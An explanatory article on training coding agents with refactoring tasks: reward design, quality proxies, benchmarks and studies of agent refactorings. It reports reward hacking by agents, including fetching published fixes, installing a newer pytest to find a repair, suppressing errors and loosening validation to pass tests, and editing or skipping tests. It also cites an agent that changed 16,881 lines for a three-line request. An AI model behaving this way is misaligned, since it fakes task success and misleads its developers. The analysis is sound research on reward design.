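# Refactoring as a training task for coding agents: behavior can be tested, quality has to be estimated

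## What refactoring is and how it becomes a training task

Refactoring means changing how a program's code is organized without changing what the program does. Examples include giving a variable a clearer name, splitting a 300-line function into several, and gathering five copies of one calculation into a single place. Programmers refactor to improve maintainability, which is how easily people or agents can understand, change and extend the code later.

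Coding agents are language models that read files, edit them and run commands until a task is done. They also refactor code, and several companies train them to do it. Training requires a numerical score for each attempt, called the reward. Tests can check whether the program still works, but they don't measure whether the code became easier to maintain. Developers therefore use proxy measures of maintainability, which can improve even when the code is no easier to maintain.

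O'Reilly's *Introduction to Refactoring* traces the word "refactoring" to "factoring", Larry Constantine's term for decomposing a program into its constituent parts. *Refactoring Object-Oriented Frameworks* (Opdyke, 1992), a doctoral thesis at the University of Illinois, defined refactorings as specific restructuring operations that preserve behavior if their preconditions hold. Renaming a method, for instance, is safe only if the new name does not clash with one already in use. Opdyke found it almost trivial to show that most of the operations preserve behavior. A few have preconditions that are undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can settle them for every program, although a tool can still establish safety in some cases.

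Martin Fowler's 1999 book on refactoring added a purpose to the definition. Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, repeated the book's wording, which defines a refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software to make it "easier to understand and cheaper ..." without changing its observable behavior. A machine can often check Opdyke's condition, but judging whether a change serves Fowler's purpose means predicting how future work on the code will go.

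### From repository to reward

A repository holds a software project's files and their history. To turn one into a training environment, developers freeze it at a single commit (a saved point in that history) inside a container, which is sealed off and holds everything the project needs to run. Scale Labs, which writes refactoring tasks for evaluating agents, installs all dependencies in advance so that the agent can build, run and test the software. Developers also remove material that would give away the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes deleting later commits, build logs and leftover compiled files and cutting off the network, because agents had been fetching the published fix instead of writing one.

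The next step is to produce the task text. At Scale Labs, engineers write it after spending time learning the codebase. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes taking it from real issues and the pull requests (proposed changes) that resolved them. Some of Xiaomi's tasks are requests from its own employees, including refactoring requests, and agents then write the tests for them.

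The agent reads the text and starts the task. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, models the agent's run as a series of actions, each with one or more tool calls, such as opening a file, editing it, searching the code or running a shell command. The result is the final state of the files, and a grader runs tests on it. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building tasks out of existing source code, adds the tests to the container only at grading, so the agent cannot read them, and gives a reward of one for success and zero for failure.

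A single attempt provides little training signal by itself, so Xiaomi samples 16 attempts at each task and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. Training then makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. If 12 attempts pass and four fail, the average is 0.75, so each pass counts for +0.25 and each failure for −0.75.

### Bug fixes have a failing test, refactorings do not

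Tests provide a lot of information about a bug fix. Environment builders sort them into fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed, and pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after. Xiaomi runs both sets with and without the reference solution, and repeats the check eight times to remove tests with unstable results. An agent that does nothing leaves the fail-to-pass tests failing and gets zero reward. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), which has agents rebuild whole projects, formally requires a valid environment to give full reward to the reference solution and none to the unchanged workspace.

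A pure refactoring has only pass-to-pass tests. The program worked before and must still work, so an agent that submits the original code untouched passes everything. In the arithmetic above, if all 16 attempts pass, each score equals the average, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, whether an attempt reorganized a module well or left it alone. If a few ambitious attempts break something, the untouched ones score above the average, and training pushes the model towards changing little.

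Some refactoring tasks come with failing tests. If the task is to rename a function, a test that calls the function by its new name fails until the function is renamed. *GLM-5* sorts its tasks into bug fixing, feature implementation, refactoring and others, and includes in the task text the requirements that an implementation must meet to fit the tests. But a test of that kind checks what the code is called and where it is located, so it can pass even if the design is as poor as before.

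So the reward needs another ingredient. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) makes the complaint about coding rewards in general: a binary reward cannot tell a good fix from a mediocre one. Xiaomi's remedy, for a subset of its coding tasks that the model usually passes, is multiplication:

R = R_test × S_sol × S_beh

R_test is the binary test reward, S_sol is a model's score for the quality of the implementation, and S_beh is its score for how the agent approached and verified the work. An attempt that fails the tests gets zero, whatever its quality scores. Two passing attempts with equal behavior scores but implementation scores of 0.9 and 0.5 now receive different rewards, so the model can learn even from a group in which every attempt passed. A test gate is a rule that withholds the quality reward from any change that fails the tests. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026)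 recommends the same arrangement for code generation, with preference scores counting only once the code runs correctly.

### Stand-ins for maintainability

A test gate leaves open where the quality score comes from. The cheapest candidates are formulas that a static analyzer, a tool that inspects code without running it, can compute in moments. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, is the number of decision points in a function plus one:

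CC = D + 1

An `if`, an `elif` and a loop each count as a decision. A function with no branches has complexity 1.

Cognitive complexity, from the code-analysis company SonarSource, is meant to measure how much effort code takes to read. It adds one for each break in the code's linear flow and, for most breaks, one more for each level of nesting around the break. Three `if` statements in a row score 3, while three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

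The Maintainability Index combines several measurements into one number, where higher is supposed to be better:

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L

Here G is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, and V is Halstead volume, a measure of size that counts the operators and operands in the code and weights that count by how many distinct ones there are. Since V and L both measure size, shortening the code nearly always raises the index, whether or not the shorter code is easier to read.

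A linter is a static analyzer that reports violations of style and quality rules, from an unused import to an overlong function. The usual score is the number of violations, sometimes per thousand lines of code. Code smells are patterns, such as duplication or an overlong method, that suggest a problem in the design. Tools can count smells, and refactoring tasks can use them as targets. *SmellBench* (2026) gives agents the names of smells and the files that contain them. A comparison from October 2026 examined whether gains on analyzer scores show up on other measures of quality.

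A model judge costs more and has no formula. A language model reads the change, perhaps runs some of the code, and returns a rating or a ranking. For most of its coding tasks Xiaomi has such a judge compare the passing attempts on five points:

- whether the approach suits the problem
- how precisely the agent carried it out
- whether the change is larger than necessary
- whether it has effects outside the task
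- whether it follows the conventions of the codebase

Xiaomi trained one model with this judge and one without. Its audits found that the model trained without it increasingly suppressed error messages, loosened validation and added code for compatibility problems that might never arise, all to improve the odds of passing tests. With the judge, patches tended to be smaller and easier to maintain. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own description of a tendency, and it covers general coding tasks rather than refactorings specifically. Judging whether a change is larger than necessary is also much easier for a bug fix than for a refactoring, where most of the work is deciding what is necessary.

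All of these are quality proxies, measurable substitutes for maintainability, and all are open to reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In bug-fixing tasks, reward hacking often looks like plain cheating. One of Xiaomi's agents, assigned a repair to the testing library pytest, installed a newer release of pytest and looked for the fix there. In a refactoring task, an agent can hack a complexity score with ordinary edits. The result is superficial churn, edits that change the code or its scores without making later work on the code easier.

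### One function, three versions

Churn and improvement can look similar, as a small example shows. The Python function below takes a kind of shipment and returns its price, delivery time in days and the desk that handles it.

```python
def quote(kind):
    price = days = desk = None

    if kind == "letter":   price = 1
    elif kind == "parcel": price = 5
    elif kind == "crate":  price = 40

    if kind == "letter":   days = 2
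    elif kind == "parcel": days = 4
    elif kind == "crate":  days = 9

    if kind == "letter":   desk = "A"
    elif kind == "parcel": desk = "B"
    elif kind == "crate":  desk = "C"

    return price, days, desk
```

It checks the same three types in three places. That makes nine decisions and a cyclomatic complexity of 10. Version A cuts the function mechanically into three helpers:

```python
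def price_of(kind):
    if kind == "letter":   return 1
    elif kind == "parcel": return 5
    elif kind == "crate":  return 40

# days_for and desk_for repeat the same three checks

def quote(kind):
    return price_of(kind), days_for(kind), desk_for(kind)
```

Version B replaces all nine checks with one lookup table:

```python
KINDS = {
    "letter": (1, 2, "A"),
    "parcel": (5, 4, "B"),
    "crate":  (40, 9, "C"),
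}

def quote(kind):
    return KINDS.get(kind, (None, None, None))
```

Tests that call `quote` with each of the three types, and with an unknown one, pass on every version.

| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cyclomatic complexity of any function | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of cyclomatic complexity over all functions | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| Sum of cognitive complexity | 9 | 9 | 0 |
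| Places to edit when adding a fourth type | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If the reward depends on the complexity of the most complex function, version A improves the score from 10 to 4 by moving the same nine checks into separate functions. Version B scores better still, but a linter that flags every function above complexity 5 flags nothing in either version. Version A is also easier to produce, because it doesn't require recognizing that the three blocks of checks repeat one another.

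Adding up the complexity of all functions reveals A's weakness. A has nine decisions and four functions that each start from 1, so its total is 13. But this measure would also penalize any useful split of a long function, since each new function adds 1. It is also easy to game. Code with three separate lookup tables, for price, days and desk, would score the same as B but still need three edits to add a fourth type.

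Adding a fourth property, such as an insurance fee, to version B means editing every row of the table, while version A needs one new helper and a longer return line. How easy code is to modify therefore depends on the modification. Version B also doesn't fully preserve behavior. Given a list instead of a string, it raises an error where the original returned three empty values, a difference few test suites would check for.

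### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), which announced GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, lists "performing large-scale refactors" among the model's training tasks, along with building projects from scratch, adding features, debugging and reviewing code. It also describes a refactoring evaluation with tasks from large, established repositories in languages that include Python, Go and OCaml. Its one example is a pull request to Gitea, an open-source code-hosting platform, that passes a context variable through the application's logic and changes 3,541 lines in 232 files. GPT-5-Codex scored 51.3% on this evaluation, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5, according to figures the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time.

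OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the company grades the refactoring tasks or what reward it used for them in training, and *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evaluation framework remains undisclosed. A score of 51.3% might mean that the tests still passed, that the result resembled the human developers' change, or something else.

OpenAI's later statements are mostly about performance. In November 2025, OpenAI gave pull-request creation, code review, frontend coding and question answering as examples of training tasks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and said the model could now do project-scale refactors. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) claims stronger performance on refactors and migrations. In November 2026, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised "cleaner code style".

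The Chinese reports describe their training setups in more detail. *GLM-5* describes more than 10,000 environments built from thousands of repositories in nine programming languages, with refactoring as one of the task types. *MiMo-V2.6* publishes its reward formulas, but they cover coding-agent tasks as a whole rather than refactoring specifically.

Cursor falls somewhere in between. Its report on Composer 2 describes a reward based on correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, with separate rewards for coding style. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar reward for its successor, Composer 2.5, that counts brevity and elegance as well as success. The Composer 2 team also watched for odd habits during training and adjusted the rewards when it found them. At one point, the model began leaving long chains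 of reasoning in code comments.

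## Checking that behavior is unchanged: SWE-Bench ProMax

OpenAI's refactoring evaluation is private, but a public benchmark of large refactorings, *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), followed in August 2026. Its 170 tasks are built from commits to open-source projects in Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Rust. An agent receives a repository and a description of the change, and it succeeds if every test passes at the end. The score doesn't measure code quality, so the benchmark is useful for seeing how well tests alone can evaluate a refactoring.

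### From 29,782 commits to 170 tasks

SWE-Bench ProMax is built from commits made after January 2025 in GitHub repositories with at least 500 stars. A commit qualified if its message contained "refactor" but not "bug fix", and it changed both test files and other files. The team set up the repository for each commit in a container and dropped the commit if the developers' own change (the reference solution) failed the tests.

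Experts, helped by language models, then reviewed the remaining changes and dropped those that were too small, too simple or confined to a single file. They rewrote every task description from scratch, because an agent can learn very little from a commit message such as "refactor auth module". Each new description has to specify which components change, how they change and which behavior must stay the same.

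The experts also removed two kinds of faulty test. Overly narrow tests require a particular implementation detail, so they reject other correct solutions. Overly broad tests check behavior that the description never mentions. Both had already been a problem in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks from Python projects. Shi and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit that found such faults in nearly 60% of its unsolved tasks.

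The surviving tasks are large. The average reference solution changes 11.5 source files and 262 lines, plus 4.5 test files. One task, from NASA's flight software F Prime, splits up an oversized header file and changes 244 files. Another renames misleading fields in the drone firmware Betaflight, such as `motorPwmProtocol`, which held the setting for every motor protocol, including those that don't use PWM.

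Many of the tasks are not pure refactorings. Shi and colleagues had a model label each task, with several labels allowed. It labeled 43.5% as containing a new feature and 41.2% as containing a bug fix. In one task, the agent has to add hour-level scheduling to a charting engine that previously handled only whole days. An agent could fail this task because it didn't add hour-level scheduling correctly, even if it preserved all the old behavior.

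ProMax only includes commits that change test files, and this has a large effect on what the benchmark measures. The updated tests should fail on the old code, so an agent that does nothing should fail the task. But a developer who reorganizes the inside of a module often has no reason to change the tests, and ProMax excludes those commits. The remaining tasks lean towards changed interfaces, with 65.3% labeled that way. ProMax therefore avoids rewarding the unchanged program partly by leaving out the refactorings where an unchanged program is most likely to pass the tests.

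### Scores and failures

Shi and colleagues ran six models in two agent programs that give a model its tools, the minimal mini-swe-agent and the better-equipped OpenHands. Each attempt was limited to 300 steps and $10.

| Model | Solved with mini-swe-agent | Solved with OpenHands | Average cost per task with OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 41.2% | $3.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 38.8% | $4.77 |
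| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 36.5% | $0.24 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 36.5% | $0.78 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | 32.9% | $0.72 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 26.5% | 19.4% | $1.49 |

The best result was 41.2%, or 70 of 170 tasks. GPT-5.2's score nearly doubled when it was run with a different agent program, a larger difference than most of those between models. The model solved 75% of the 20 C tasks and 19% of the 26 Java tasks, but these percentages are rough because there were so few tasks in each language.

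All six models date from early 2026 or before. Shi and colleagues contrast their result with scores above 75% on SWE-bench Verified, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports a top score of 97.00% on that benchmark as of September 1, 2026. Current agents would probably do better on ProMax too, so 41.2% is best read as a score for models of that generation.

The failure analysis covers Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On changes of up to about five files, the agents edited roughly as many files as the developers had, but on larger changes they edited fewer. The 90th percentile was about 20 files for reference solutions and about 10 for agent attempts. The agents often edited the core of the refactoring but missed call sites, configuration files or test fixtures that needed the same change, and the inconsistency made the tests fail. Failed attempts also took more steps than successful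 ones. Some agents repeatedly made an edit, hit a test failure and reverted the edit, without ever reaching the remaining files.

Tests catch this kind of unfinished change only if it breaks something. If an agent renames a function but keeps the old name as an alias, it can leave half the callers unchanged and the code will still run.

### The unchanged program

When a refactoring keeps the interface the same, a reward based only on tests favors making no changes. Suppose a share b of edited attempts break some behavior and the tests catch a share d of those. Edited attempts then receive an average reward of 1 − bd, while an attempt that changes nothing receives 1. With b = 0.3 and d = 0.8, the average for edited attempts is 0.76.

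Multiplying the test result by a quality score helps less than it might seem to. If breakage is unrelated to quality, editing pays only when

(1 − bd) × new quality > old quality

With the same numbers, the new code has to score 1.32 times as high as the old. Code that starts at 0.6 has to reach 0.79 before the attempt is worth the risk, so the reward discourages modest improvements.

It is better to reward improvement over the original, so that an unchanged program gets zero. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) scores agents this way on 188 tasks from merged pull requests in Python projects. Its 92 automatic rules cover documentation, error handling, library use, coding style and program logic. The score is the share of relevant rules that the code satisfies after the change minus the share it satisfied before. An output is scored only if it first passes task-specific checks that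 it preserved the original functionality. As a training reward, this would remove the penalty for trying, since a broken attempt and an unchanged program would both get zero. Other benchmarks check that the requested change took place. SWE-Refactor and CodeTaste both combine tests with structural criteria, according to the survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026).

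Agents often failed the preservation checks in SWE-NFI. Xue and colleagues ran eight combinations of agent and model five times on every task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed with 70.0% of its valid outputs, meaning those that were non-empty and parsed as Python, or about 66% if invalid outputs count as failures. OpenAI's Codex passed with 64.8%. Three older models passed with 59% to 67% of their valid outputs in the Aider agent but only 5% to 12% in mini-SWE-agent, which suggests that the agent program caused the difference.

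The best agent may have broken the program in more or fewer than 30% of cases. The checks examine the source code without running it, so they may miss a change that shows up only when the program runs, and the team discarded tasks that it could not check this way. It validated each set of checks against one human solution, so a check may also reject a different solution that is equally sound. The tasks cover more than refactoring, and 90 of the 188 concern documentation, such as adding type annotations.

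### What tests miss and what they wrongly reject

Tests are evidence only about the behavior they exercise. *SemaDiff* (Ayub, Konstantinou et al., 2026) gives an example from an Apache project. The method `getTokenList` copied an array into a new list and returned it. A developer shortened this to one line, `return Arrays.asList(tokens)`. The new version returns the same elements, so a test that only reads the list passes. But the list now has a fixed size and shares its storage with the original array. A caller that adds an element crashes, and one that replaces an element silently changes the array as well.

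Automated refactoring tools make similar mistakes. Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, describe one in the development environment IntelliJ IDEA, which moved a conditional into a new method:

```java
// before: reads x[0] only if c is true
if (c) System.out.println(x[0]);
else   System.out.println("ok");

// after: reads x[0] before g even starts
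g(c, x[0]);
```

Java evaluates a method's arguments before calling it. If `c` is false and the array is empty, the old code prints "ok" and the new code crashes. A test catches this only if it combines those two conditions. According to Gheyi and colleagues, even experienced IntelliJ developers did not understand the problem from the first bug report.

Tests can also fail when behavior hasn't changed. If a refactoring renames `getTokenList`, a Java test that calls the old name no longer compiles. Somebody has to update the test, and if the grader's tests use the new name, the task description has to provide it. Otherwise the agent fails for choosing a different name that is just as good.

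Flaky tests, which pass or fail on the same code depending on timing, network access or chance, add noise to the results. If every test must pass and ten tests each fail at random 2% of the time, about 18% of correct attempts fail. Xiaomi's eight repeat runs help guard against this.

The agent can also change the tests by deleting an assertion, loosening a comparison or marking a test as skipped. Forbidding all edits to test files would prevent this in bug-fixing tasks, but an agent that renames a class during a refactoring has a legitimate reason to edit dozens of tests. The usual solution is to let the agent edit its own copies of the tests, then grade its work with a protected set of hidden tests. This again requires a task description precise enough for the agent's interfaces to match the ones the hidden tests use.

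### The arithmetic of missed breakage

The shares b and d also determine how much broken code earns a reward. Of 100 attempts with b = 0.3 and d = 0.8, 30 break something and the tests catch 24. The other six pass together with the 70 sound attempts, so 6 of 76 rewarded attempts, or about 8%, are broken. In general:

broken share of rewarded attempts = b(1 − d) / (b(1 − d) + 1 − b)

Measured values are close to this. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models simplify or speed up small Python programs from three standard benchmarks. They then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs and counted any difference in output as a change in behavior. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the refactorings changed behavior, for a total of 933 out of 3,538. The benchmarks' tests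 missed 202 of the 933. If every refactoring that preserved behavior passed those tests, 7.2% of the passing refactorings had changed behavior.

That experiment used old models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o, and a current model would probably break these small programs less often. But preserving behavior in real repositories is much harder, and their tests may be weaker. More tests did not help in this experiment. The benchmark with 21 tests per problem missed 22% of the broken refactorings, about the same as the one with three.

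The formula describes a single batch of attempts, but the mix of attempts changes during training. A broken attempt that passes the tests gets the same test reward as a sound one, so the test reward doesn't discourage breakage that the tests miss. If training eliminated all the breakage that the tests catch in the example, and the remaining kinds of attempts kept their relative proportions, the model would still break behavior in 8% of its attempts, all of them undetected. Adding a quality score could make this worse, because deleting an awkward special case makes a function shorter and simpler, which raises the reward if no test covers that case.

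### Stronger checks and their costs

The most direct improvement is to use the old program as the standard. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes R2E, a system that does this for functions in GitHub repositories. A language model writes a test harness with inputs and any setup the function needs. The model doesn't have to predict the right outputs, because the harness runs the original function and the new one on the same inputs and compares the results. For example, the harness for a function that indexes a folder of radio signal files creates a temporary folder, fills it with files, runs both versions on it and compares properties of each entry, such as its size and position.

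R2E was designed to grade newly generated functions, but the same comparison suits refactoring, where the new code should behave like the original. The main difficulty is getting a harness that works. R2E tests each generated harness by comparing the original function with itself, and only about half passed. Many of the others supplied arguments of the wrong type or data in the wrong format. A quarter of the errors were failed comparisons, partly because comparing complicated objects often requires knowing which of their attributes matter. The working harnesses covered about 95% of the branches in the code.

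Running the comparisons also takes computing time. With 2,000 inputs and 16 attempts per task, a training run would execute new code 32,000 times for each task. The inputs must also be legal, or the check will report differences that no real caller could produce. Dristi and Dwyer used input constraints that GPT-4 inferred and people validated.

Comparing functions one by one stops working when a refactoring changes their names, arguments or boundaries. The two versions then have to be compared at an outer interface that stays the same. This can be easy for a whole program. Jain also reports that a team checked a C-to-Rust translation of the compression library Zopfli against the original on a million inputs. Inside a library, there may be no such interface. SemaDiff has a model write a small class that calls the changed code through public methods and compiles against both versions. The same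 tests are then run through that class before and after the refactoring.

On 183 commits from Java projects, SemaDiff raised no false alarms but found only about 59% of the commits that changed behavior. Tests that went through the projects' existing callers exposed only about 15% of the changes it detected, so the new classes were essential. Using a check like this in a reward would rarely penalize a sound refactoring, but it could not replace the project's own tests.

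Writing new tests after the refactoring takes less work but is riskier, because a model that reads only the new code may mistake bugs in that code for intended behavior. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that large rewrites that preserved the code's behavior substantially altered the generated tests, while small edits that changed its behavior often went unnoticed.

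A model can also judge whether behavior changed by reading the two versions of the code, without running them. Gheyi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 recognized 93.8% of 226 known refactoring bugs. But 185 of the 226 were compilation errors, which a compiler finds anyway, and the programs were at most 28 lines long. Every case was a bug, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. Ayub and colleagues measured these by asking three models directly whether a commit changed behavior. More than 15% of the commits that each model flagged had preserved behavior.

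Mutation testing estimates how much the existing tests would catch. A tool plants small errors in the original program, one at a time, and runs the suite on each altered version. In the shipping function, it might change a crate's delivery time from nine days to eight. If the tests check only prices, they all pass and miss the error. The share of planted errors that the suite detects is a rough estimate of d, and developers can use it to discard poorly tested repositories or to add tests where errors were missed. With 500 planted errors and a two-minute suite, this takes nearly 17 hours of machine time, but only once per task. The estimate can be too high, because planted errors are usually small local changes, while refactoring mistakes include subtler ones, such as returning a shared array where the old code returned a copy.

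For small functions, a proof can replace sampling. A formal equivalence checker translates both versions into logical formulas, and a solver searches for an input on which they differ. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the two versions agree on every permitted input. Proofs quickly get harder when the code has loops, shared data or calls to external systems, and no procedure can decide whether any two programs are equivalent in all cases. Someone also has to define which inputs are permitted. The lookup table for shipping quotes is equivalent to the original function if the input must be a string, but not if it may be a list.

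## What coding agents change when they refactor open-source projects

Commits to public projects show what agents change when they refactor code outside benchmarks. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,998 commits that agents made to Java files in 1,613 GitHub projects, after filtering out tutorials, coursework and copies of other repositories. OpenAI's Codex made 89.3% of the commits, so the results mostly describe one product as it was in 2025. People may also have edited the agents' code before committing it.

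The team detected refactorings with RefactoringMiner, a tool that parses each file before and after a commit and matches the differences against 103 kinds of refactoring. These include Rename Variable and Extract Method, which moves part of a method into a new method. The tool found 51,412 refactorings.

### Refactoring mixed with other work

In the study's first version, from November 2025, 53.9% of the refactorings were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. This suggests the agents often refactored while doing something else. The revised version reports more than three times as many refactorings in the same commits and a lower share, 36.6%.

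Both figures are rough measures of mixing. The team searched the messages for patterns that include "fix" and "add", so a bug fix with a few renames can be counted as a deliberate refactoring, and a pure refactoring with an uninformative message is counted as other work.

People also mix refactoring with other work, possibly more often than agents do. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and agent patches for 128 Java issues, none of which asked for refactoring. Refactoring appeared in 36.7% of the human patches and 21.4% of the 3,691 agent patches. The agents ran on older models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. Agent patches that included refactoring compiled less often than those that didn't, and were no more likely to solve the issue.

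Agents can also change far more code than they were asked to. Tian and colleagues describe a GitHub project in which an issue was opened to remove three lines of dead code, and the agent produced 16,881 lines of changes across 89 files.

Commits that mix refactoring with a new feature or bug fix make it harder for a reviewer to check that the refactoring left behavior unchanged. They are also harder to use as training data, because any before-and-after comparison of quality includes the effects of the other change.

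### Renames, type changes and extractions

Horikawa and colleagues sorted the refactorings by the part of the code they change and compared each category's share with that in an earlier study of human refactoring.

| What the refactoring changes | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Only the signatures of classes, methods or fields ("high-level") | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Signatures and the code inside ("medium-level") | 20.0% | 20.7% |
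| Only the code inside methods ("low-level") | 27.6% | 24.4% |

The first version showed a wider gap between agents and people, with 35.8% of agents' refactorings at the low level, and concluded that agents prefer local edits to design changes. In the revised figures, agents and people differ by at most about three percentage points. They were not doing the same tasks, so a difference that small may not mean much.

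The levels are also a poor measure of how ambitious a refactoring is. Renaming a method counts as high-level even though it may take only a moment's thought, and so does moving a class to another package, which may require a redesign. The most common individual operations were modest for both agents and people. Agents most often renamed variables (7.6%) and changed variable types (6.8%), while people most often changed the types of variables (7.7%) and parameters (6.2%).

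The difference between agents and people is clearer in comparisons of similar work. In the issue fixes that Tian and colleagues studied, agents tended to extract variables, which gives an expression a name, while people more often extracted whole methods. They also cite Ottenhof and colleagues, who compared pull requests in 86 Java projects and found that agents' refactorings were heavily concentrated on annotations, the labels attached to Java classes and methods.

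Agents and human developers also differ in their stated reasons for refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues had a model classify the purpose of each agent commit and compared the results with an earlier study of developers at Microsoft. Removing duplication was the main purpose of 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for the human developers. Maintainability accounted for 52.5% of the agents' commits and 11.7% of the human refactorings, but this category is vague, and it came up in eight of the 12 cases where two human annotators disagreed about a commit's purpose.

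### How far the quality measures moved

To measure the effect on quality, the team ran a static analyzer before and after each of the 3,907 commits that contained a refactoring and had a message suggesting one. The median change in the number of code smells was zero. The mean change was a drop of 6.6 design smells and 32.9 implementation smells per commit, so a small number of commits removed many smells.

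Size and complexity changed a little more. For medium-level refactorings, the median change was 15 fewer lines per class and a drop of 2 in the summed cyclomatic complexity of the class's methods. High-level refactorings barely changed these measures. Low-level refactorings slightly shortened methods but raised their cyclomatic complexity by 0.08.

Results for Python are similar. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) applied a machine-learned quality classifier to 747 commits from agents' refactoring pull requests. By its estimate, maintainability improved in 14.9% of the commits and modularity in 9.5%. About 24% of the changed files had more warnings from the linter Pylint after the change. Developers still merged 73.5% of the pull requests.

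These measurements can't establish that agents mostly produce churn, because a good rename leaves the line count, the complexity and usually the smell count unchanged. The Betaflight task in SWE-Bench ProMax, for example, replaces the misleading name `motorPwmProtocol`, which could save a reader from a real mistake. Almukhtar and colleagues inspected 100 commits in which their classifier detected no improvement, and many contained small edits of this kind that could plausibly help. The classifier also tended to report better maintainability where the code had become shorter, and a rename rarely shortens code.

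A large metric change can also be cosmetic. The biggest reductions Horikawa and colleagues found came from extracting subclasses, which shortened the original class by a median of 87.5 lines. But much of that code moved into a new class, and the team didn't calculate totals for the whole project. Splitting a class can make each part easier to understand or scatter the same logic over more files, and both would look the same in these figures.

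In the field data, agents rarely remove large numbers of code smells. Their renames and type changes are worth making only if they make later work easier, which none of these studies measured. Merge rates can't establish this either, since a reviewer may accept a change simply because it looks harmless.

### Effects outside the edited file

Metrics for a single file also miss damage to the code that depends on it. In *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, refactor 150 files from 15 Java projects such as Guava and JUnit. They chose files with at least one linter violation and some connection to the rest of the project. Each model refactored each file once from a single prompt and once in a workflow with separate planning and checking steps. Both setups gave the model a list of the methods that other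 files call.

Of the 1,455 complete results, the team's screening rules flagged 93.8% as high risk and only eight as low risk. This split reflects the rules more than the refactorings. Five changes to imports and other dependencies were enough for a high-risk label, and raising the threshold to 20 still left 82.6% flagged in the subset where the team could check the effect. The team did not compile the results, and only 65 had conclusive test outcomes. Sixty of those passed, including 50 that the rules flagged as high risk.

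More direct evidence of damage came from 106 results (7.3%) that removed or changed something another file apparently still used. About a third of the original files had no detected callers, so the rate for the others was closer to 11%. A refactoring of Guava's `IntMath` class appeared to break 42 callers, the most of any result. A compiler would catch many of these errors, and an agent with access to the whole project could update the callers, but the models in this experiment could return only one file.

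Refactorings that broke callers also tended to remove more linter violations. This may be partly because files with many violations offered more to remove and were harder to change safely. Even so, a reward that counted removed violations without checking the rest of the project could favor some of the most damaging refactorings.

### Behavior and the starting quality of the code

Refactoring can improve messy code the most, but smaller models also break such code more often. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested this on 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems. They measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 based on the number and severity of code smells. Borg and Tornhill work at CodeScene, the company behind the metric. Half of the files scored at least 9, which CodeScene considers healthy.

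The five open-weight models refactored all 5,000 files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the agent Claude Code, which ran on the same model, refactored 1,000.

| | Passed tests, healthy code | Passed tests, unhealthy code | Passed and raised CodeHealth, healthy code | Passed and raised CodeHealth, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 19.2% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% | 50.1% | 69.3% |
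| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 80.7% | 72.2% | 21.6% | 34.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.1% | 53.0% | 38.4% | 43.5% |
| GLM-4-32B | 60.1% | 50.0% | 27.2% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% | 25.1% | 27.4% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 46.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% | 18.2% |

The open-weight models passed the tests 9 to 15 percentage points less often on unhealthy code. For Sonnet and Claude Code the difference was small and not statistically significant. CodeHealth is also a weak predictor of whether refactoring an individual file will fail. Predictive models that combined it with file size and a measure of the language model's uncertainty did only slightly better than chance.

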